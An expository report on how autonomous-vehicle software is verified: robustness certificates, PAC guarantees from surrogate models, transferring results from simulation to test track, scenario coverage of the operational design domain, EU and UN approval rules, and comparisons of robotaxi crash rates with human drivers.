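The certificates match the drives in 10 of 12 cases. The highway results are weaker evidence than the arterial ones, because Ghalan and colleagues chose T by observing when cars left the lane on the highway. They used the same value on the arterial road, where four of six cases match. In the other two, they found combinations of strengths that push the average over the limit, but these require the strength to change from place to place, which it doesn't do in a simulated lap.

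Two of the matches are also less convincing than they appear in the table. In fog and in low sun, the network trained on clear images left its lane on every lap of the arterial road. Yet at full strength, the average steering change was only 69 percent of the limit in fog and 37 percent in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have wrongly certified the network in both conditions. The network failed the check because of weaker conditions, and the average change was largest at 41 percent fog and 60 percent low sun. Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence of failures between the test cases. But the laps took place at full strength, so the weaker conditions can't explain why the car left its lane there.

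The certificate proves that the average steering change stays within the limit for the chosen positions and blends, but not that the car stays in its lane. An average over the route can miss lane departures because an error to the left in one place cancels an error to the right in another. Once the car drifts, its camera also records views from positions that the check didn't include. Each change is measured against the network's own steering in clear weather, so a network that steered badly in all weather could pass.

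### A probabilistic guarantee for InterFuser

InterFuser, one of the four driving agents that the VIVAS researchers tested, is far larger than these steering networks. Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) treat it as a black box in *QuantiVA*. They run it many times in CARLA, fit a small network to the results and prove properties of that network.

The tests used five kinds of situation, such as emergency braking and a pedestrian crossing the road. Four of these had two locations each and the fifth had one, making nine cases. Each case has 12 parameters. Eight describe the weather, and the other four describe things such as the speed of another car. For a choice θ of all 12 values, ρ(θ) is the smallest distance between InterFuser's car and any other road user during the run. This distance must be at least 0.2 metres.

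The small network, called a surrogate, predicts this distance from the parameters. The margin λ is the largest difference between prediction and simulation in a further sample of runs. A verification tool then tries to prove that the surrogate's prediction minus λ is at least 0.2 metres for every θ. In one emergency-braking case, λ was 8.21 metres, which makes the proof very hard. Restricting the sun's height to the upper half of its range reduced λ to 1.32 metres. The surrogate then had to predict at least 1.52 metres for every θ in the restricted range, and the proof succeeded.

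The method gives two kinds of guarantee, both with 99.9 percent confidence. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

- **PAC-model safety.** The surrogate's prediction minus λ meets the requirement for every θ, and the surrogate is wrong by more than λ for at most 1 percent of parameter choices.
- **PAC safety.** InterFuser meets the requirement for at least 99 percent of parameter choices.

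The sample size comes from a formula that requires at least 1,582 runs for a 1 percent error rate and 99.9 percent confidence. PAC safety doesn't depend on the surrogate. By ordinary statistics, 688 randomly chosen runs without a violation would justify a claim of PAC safety at the same levels.

Five of the nine cases received at least the weaker guarantee. Two of these were PAC-model safe over the whole range of parameters, and two more over part of it. In the other four cases, InterFuser violated the requirement in some runs.

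Collisions are still possible under both guarantees. In a 14-day search of one PAC-safe case, Li and colleagues found six violations. None were in the part of the range that was PAC-model safe, which suggests that the stronger guarantee is more informative. But even PAC-model safety allows the surrogate to be badly wrong for 1 percent of parameter choices, and a car that crashed in 1 percent of emergency stops would be unacceptable. The percentages also refer to parameters drawn evenly from their ranges in a simulator, while real traffic has a different mix of speeds and weather.

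The surrogate also helped reveal excessive caution in InterFuser. Li and colleagues looked at the runs where λ was unusually large and found that InterFuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road because it had reacted to a red light that was still far away or didn't exist. As with TCP, counting only collisions could easily hide this behavior.

The simulations took 390 hours per case on average, while fitting the surrogate, analysing it and proving its properties took about five minutes.

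## What a passed check does not show about a car on the road

A passed check covers a model of a car in one configuration. An engineer can draw conclusions about the car on the road only if it behaves like the model and the checked configurations represent the roads and traffic it will meet. A regulator then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to let the car drive without a human.

### Late and missed detections

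Most of the models described so far give the car perfect knowledge of its surroundings. In the crossing with the careful pedestrian, suppose instead that the car's sensors lag by one tick, so the car reacts to where the pedestrian was at the end of the previous tick. If the pedestrian's moves are "stay, step", the pedestrian enters cell 2 while the car, in cell 1, still detects an empty road and drives on. The no-collision formula held for this car with perfect sensors, but it fails with the delay. The cautious car, which waits until it has detected the pedestrian on the far side, still satisfies the formula and arrives only one tick later.

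A modeller can include delays and use the checker to find which ways of driving still avoid collisions. Missed detections are harder to deal with, because if the model lets the sensors miss a pedestrian indefinitely, the checker finds a collision for every car that keeps driving when it detects nobody. To get a useful result, the modeller has to limit how long the sensors can miss a pedestrian, for example to three time steps in a row, and support that limit with evidence from real sensors.

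A check can pass because its model assumes faster detection or stronger braking than the real car achieves. If the software takes one second too long to detect a pedestrian, a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 15 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs another 14 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², but 28 metres if a wet road and worn tyres allow only 4 m/s². A check that assumes instant detection and dry-road braking would pass a gap of 20 metres where the real car might need 43.

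Perception software can help by reporting its uncertainty. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The set contains the right answer with a probability that the designer chooses, for example 99 percent. A model checker could treat the set as a nondeterministic choice and explore every answer in it. But the 99 percent is an average over situations like those the designer used for calibration, and the errors could cluster in fog or at night.

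### Simulated failures on a real test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how well simulator results carry over to a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their method draws random values from a formally specified scenario and doesn't explore every state, but the Grenoble scenarios would also have to move from a simulator to a real car.

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open driving software. The researchers scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a detailed copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. Three values vary: the pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres, and then stands still for 1 to 3 seconds. The safety property is

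G (dist > 2.5 m),

where G means "always", like □, and dist is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The corners of the car are about 2.3 metres from its centre, so the property excludes little more than actual contact at a corner.

About 2 percent of 1,294 simulations violated the property. Fremont and colleagues grouped similar results and chose seven test cases for the track: two failures, three passes that lay close to failures, and two clear successes. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

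| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
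| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulated failures recurred in five of eight track runs, and one of these was a collision with the dummy. Of the 15 runs the simulator had predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. If the simulator's predictions had been unrelated to the outcomes, a split at least this favourable would have occurred less than once in a hundred times. The predictions were therefore informative, but eight runs are too few to estimate the recurrence rate precisely. If the runs were independent, they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

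The individual distances are less reassuring. The first run of M3 was a very near miss, although the simulated car had kept almost six metres away. The distances in the five runs of M2 ranged from 3 to 14 metres.

Part of the variation arose because the platform couldn't start the dummy automatically after a set delay. Someone had to start a countdown when the car moved off and press a button at the end. To separate these timing errors from the simulator's errors, the researchers took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in space or time and treats one second as equal to one metre. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 on this scale. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model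 the uphill slope accurately. Fremont and colleagues also mention differences in the laser data and in the computers that ran Apollo.

The five repeated simulations of a run also differed from each other, by 1 to 4 on average, although the simulator is deterministic. The variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, so one simulation doesn't establish how the software behaves in a test case.

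Engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road if the real car stayed close enough to the simulated one, much as the error bound L transfers a guarantee from a straight path to a curved one. If the two cars are never more than δ metres apart, a simulated distance of more than 2.5 + δ metres guarantees more than 2.5 metres on the road. The smallest measured deviation was about 5 metres, which would require a simulated distance of more than about 7.5 metres, before any allowance for timing. None of the seven test cases comes close to that. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car.

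They also replayed the recordings to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, the planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. A model checker can find this kind of fault even if its model assumes perfect sensors. A check of the planner alone might therefore have exposed most of these failures, though not the one that led to the collision.

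Track tests are too slow to replace simulation. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scene and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, running each of the 9,700 Grenoble scenarios once would take almost 400 half-days, not counting setup.

### From a few configurations to the whole ODD

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. The European Commission's rules for automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among these conditions. A proof covers one map with one set of actors, but a robotaxi's ODD includes thousands of junctions with ever-changing traffic.

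Horel and colleagues write that current methods of generating scenarios "never test the complete ODD" and cover only particular situations, such as overtaking on a highway. They conclude that these methods can't verify a car's full safety. Their own method has the same limit, because someone still has to choose each configuration, and the ten they tested use only three kinds of map.

The usual response is to describe the ODD systematically and derive a catalogue of scenarios from it. Suppose an engineer describes a town by ten features, such as road layout, weather, time of day and number of cyclists, with five possible values each. That gives 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. Combinatorial testing, which researchers have used to derive tests for an emergency braking system from its ODD, needs far fewer tests. If every pair of values must occur together in at least one test, there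 are 45 pairs of features with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen tests are enough. But these tests can miss a fault that requires three particular values, such as a wet road, low sun and a cyclist on the left.

The EU rules divide scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (including rare events and bad weather) and failure (a component breaks down). The Grenoble configurations contain many dangerous encounters but no weather or broken components, so they could cover only some of these scenarios. International guidance also has gaps. The framework for scenario-based safety evaluation in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* applies only to limited-access highways, which excludes most places where a car meets pedestrians.

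Accident data and traffic recordings help add situations that nobody thought of to a scenario catalogue. France's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), describes how to extend scenario lists from both and expects to keep updating the lists. This makes sense for situations that are dangerous whoever is driving, but past accidents mostly involved human drivers, and software makes different mistakes. A list of human drivers' accidents is unlikely to include a car that repeatedly inches forward while a pedestrian hesitates, as Apollo did before its collision.

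Longer lists of scenarios also make selection harder. The French government's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* identifies selection as a main challenge, because the number of scenarios has to stay manageable but they should still represent what the car will encounter.

Engineers can estimate how much is missing. Suppose they sort 1,000 recorded traffic conflicts into types and find 30 types that occur only once. A standard estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts the chance that the next conflict is of a new type at about 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types and applies only to the kind of traffic they recorded. It doesn't identify the missing types, so nobody can build a configuration for them.

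A developer can also narrow the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, known as its operational design domain (ODD). The EU's 2022 rules apply to vehicles that drive in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a predefined parking facility. Automated parking is the most favourable case for exhaustive checking. At 2 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within half a metre, and a checker could plausibly cover every aisle and ramp of one garage. The EU removed its limit on the number of such vehicles in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

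### Four autopilots and the most critical cases

The 2024 tests of Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators took another approach to coverage. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* starts from the observation that a car never deals with the whole road network at once. It reacts to what it can currently see, which the study calls a vista. There are three types:

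- a road vista, with obstacles ahead and no junction in sight;
- a merging vista, where the car joins a road and has to give way;
- a crossing vista, where its route crosses a junction that others use.

In a separate theorem, Bozga and Sifakis show that a journey is safe if the car drives safely in each successive vista. The testers therefore needed only small scenes for each type of vista, with the tested car, a vehicle approaching the point of conflict and another vehicle beyond it. They calculated the tightest positions and speeds at which a safe decision is still possible. A car that handles these cases should also handle easier ones, so a few critical tests would represent many others.

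The accidents they found came mainly from autopilots that overestimated what the car could do as it switched from approaching carefully to crossing. An invented example shows why random tests seldom catch this. A car waits at a junction and needs to travel 16 metres to clear it. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it takes 4 seconds, so a vehicle approaching at 15 m/s has to be at least 60 metres away. If the autopilot assumes an acceleration of 3 m/s², it calculates a crossing time of 3.3 seconds and accepts a gap of 49 metres. The mistake causes a crash only if the other vehicle is between 49 and 60 metres away and doesn't brake. A tester who picks distances at random between 0 and 200 metres will pick one in this range about once in 18 runs. If two more values each have to fall in an equally narrow range, only about one run in 6,000 meets all three conditions.

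For every failure, the method can show that the crash was avoidable because a safe decision was possible. It also found excessive caution, which wastes road space and can cause congestion.

The coverage argument is weaker than the individual findings because it assumes that the car perceives each vista correctly, that other vehicles obey the traffic rules, and that an autopilot which passes a tight test will pass a looser one. The track study gives reason to doubt the last assumption. Its simulated failures formed two separate clusters, one with early starts and short walks and one with late starts and long walks, so danger doesn't always increase steadily in one direction.

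The study also calls model-based verification of a complete driving system "virtually impossible", because the system and its environment are too complex and its AI components are black boxes. That is a fair judgement of the whole system, but it doesn't rule out proofs about parts of it, and the theorem about successive vistas is one example.

### What regulators ask for

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The first of the two texts is a UN Regulation, expected to become No. 185, which lets authorities approve a type of vehicle and recognise each other's approvals. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will then enter into force unless more than one-fifth do so (United Nations, 2026). The second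 is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States take up through their own procedures.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must submit a safety case, with arguments and evidence for each claim about the car. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither the UN Regulation nor the GTR prescribes a fixed series of tests. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system and must keep monitoring its cars after approval.

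Scenario evidence is central to the safety case. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, a company that sells tools for measuring test coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must describe how it finds, generates and selects scenarios and how they provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". It must also state the metrics and targets it uses to judge coverage. Assessors then consider the results of simulation, track tests and road tests together. Because the quoted paragraphs count road tests as evidence, they don't support Foretellix's further claim that miles driven are not evidence.

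The regulation lets the manufacturer define what coverage is "reasonable", subject to the assessor's acceptance. The UN forum may adopt a guidance document, now being prepared, in March 2027. One proposal for it, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), lists four criteria for judging coverage: the operating environment, the car's driving abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these can robustly document coverage alone. Another Commission proposal calls for manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose, but it removes earlier references to statistical methods for sample sizes. Two manufacturers could therefore claim reasonable coverage with very different test sets.

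SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering association, would let assessors point out missing scenarios and ask for different starting conditions. A manufacturer with a formal model could respond by changing the configuration and generating new tests.

Formal proof is not one of the three kinds of testing, and the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes don't mention it. But a safety case can include other evidence, so a manufacturer could use a proof to support a particular claim, for example that the planner never causes a crash with a vehicle ahead. The manufacturer would then need separate evidence for each assumption behind the proof:

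| Assumption | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The sensors report every road user within a stated time | Track and road recordings with independently measured positions |
| The car can brake at the assumed rate | Brake tests on wet and dry roads |
| Other vehicles stay within the assumed speeds and accelerations | Traffic recordings, and a monitor in the car |
| The model matches the software | Automatic translation of the code, or checks while driving |
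| The configurations represent the ODD | A scenario catalogue with coverage measurements |

According to the preamble to the EU rules on self-driving cars, the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" that are relevant to the vehicle's use. Manufacturers must also describe their methods and tools for verification. The rules require the car to be safe when nothing is broken but the sensors miss an object or report one that isn't there, so a proof that assumes perfect sensing can't meet this requirement.

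The EU and UN rules both compare the car with human driving, which a no-collision proof doesn't do. The EU defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. In its comments on the UN draft, the US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected that the standard of a competent and careful driver "lacks objective measurement criteria".

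### What crash rates can show

One way to compare a car with human drivers is to count crashes. In July 2026, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, which it summarises in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Between 2021 and 2024, the cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

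The two kinds of record aren't directly comparable because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To adjust for this, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police. For example, they counted every crash in which an airbag opened. Of 736 crashes across all companies, on public roads with the automation switched on, only 22 percent met this standard. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company.

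These judgements could be wrong in individual cases, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain a threefold difference. Chance can't explain it either, because 64 crashes in 50 million miles are compatible with a true rate of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million. Human drivers don't report some serious crashes, which if anything makes their rate look too low.

Crash rates reflect everything a model leaves out, including worn tyres, missed detections and how people actually behave around the car. They also include collisions that many models ignore, such as those in which the car is hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. A proof about the car's own driving could help explain the first figure, but the second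 also depends on the drivers behind.

However, Waymo's results vary by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, though that figure is based on few miles. According to TechSpot, a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark than of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN standard refers to a competent and careful driver. A car can also have fewer crashes overall and still fail in situations that people handle easily, an objection made in the study of the four autopilots to comparisons with human drivers in general.

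A crash rate also applies only to the conditions in which the company measured it. The miles in the study were mostly on city streets, and TechSpot reported that Waymo has since recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. A good record in one operational design domain (ODD) doesn't cover an extension of it, just as a proof for one configuration doesn't cover another.

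Measuring rare outcomes such as deaths takes far more driving than measuring common ones. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death in 50 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars stay below one death per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death.

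Software updates make it harder to judge safety from road miles, because miles driven before an update count only if the new version drives at least as well. Suppose an update raises the crash rate from 1.28 to 2.28 per million miles. The fleet would have to drive roughly ten million miles, with about ten extra crashes, before the increase could be reliably distinguished from chance. If the model covers that kind of fault, a bounded check could find it on the night of the change.
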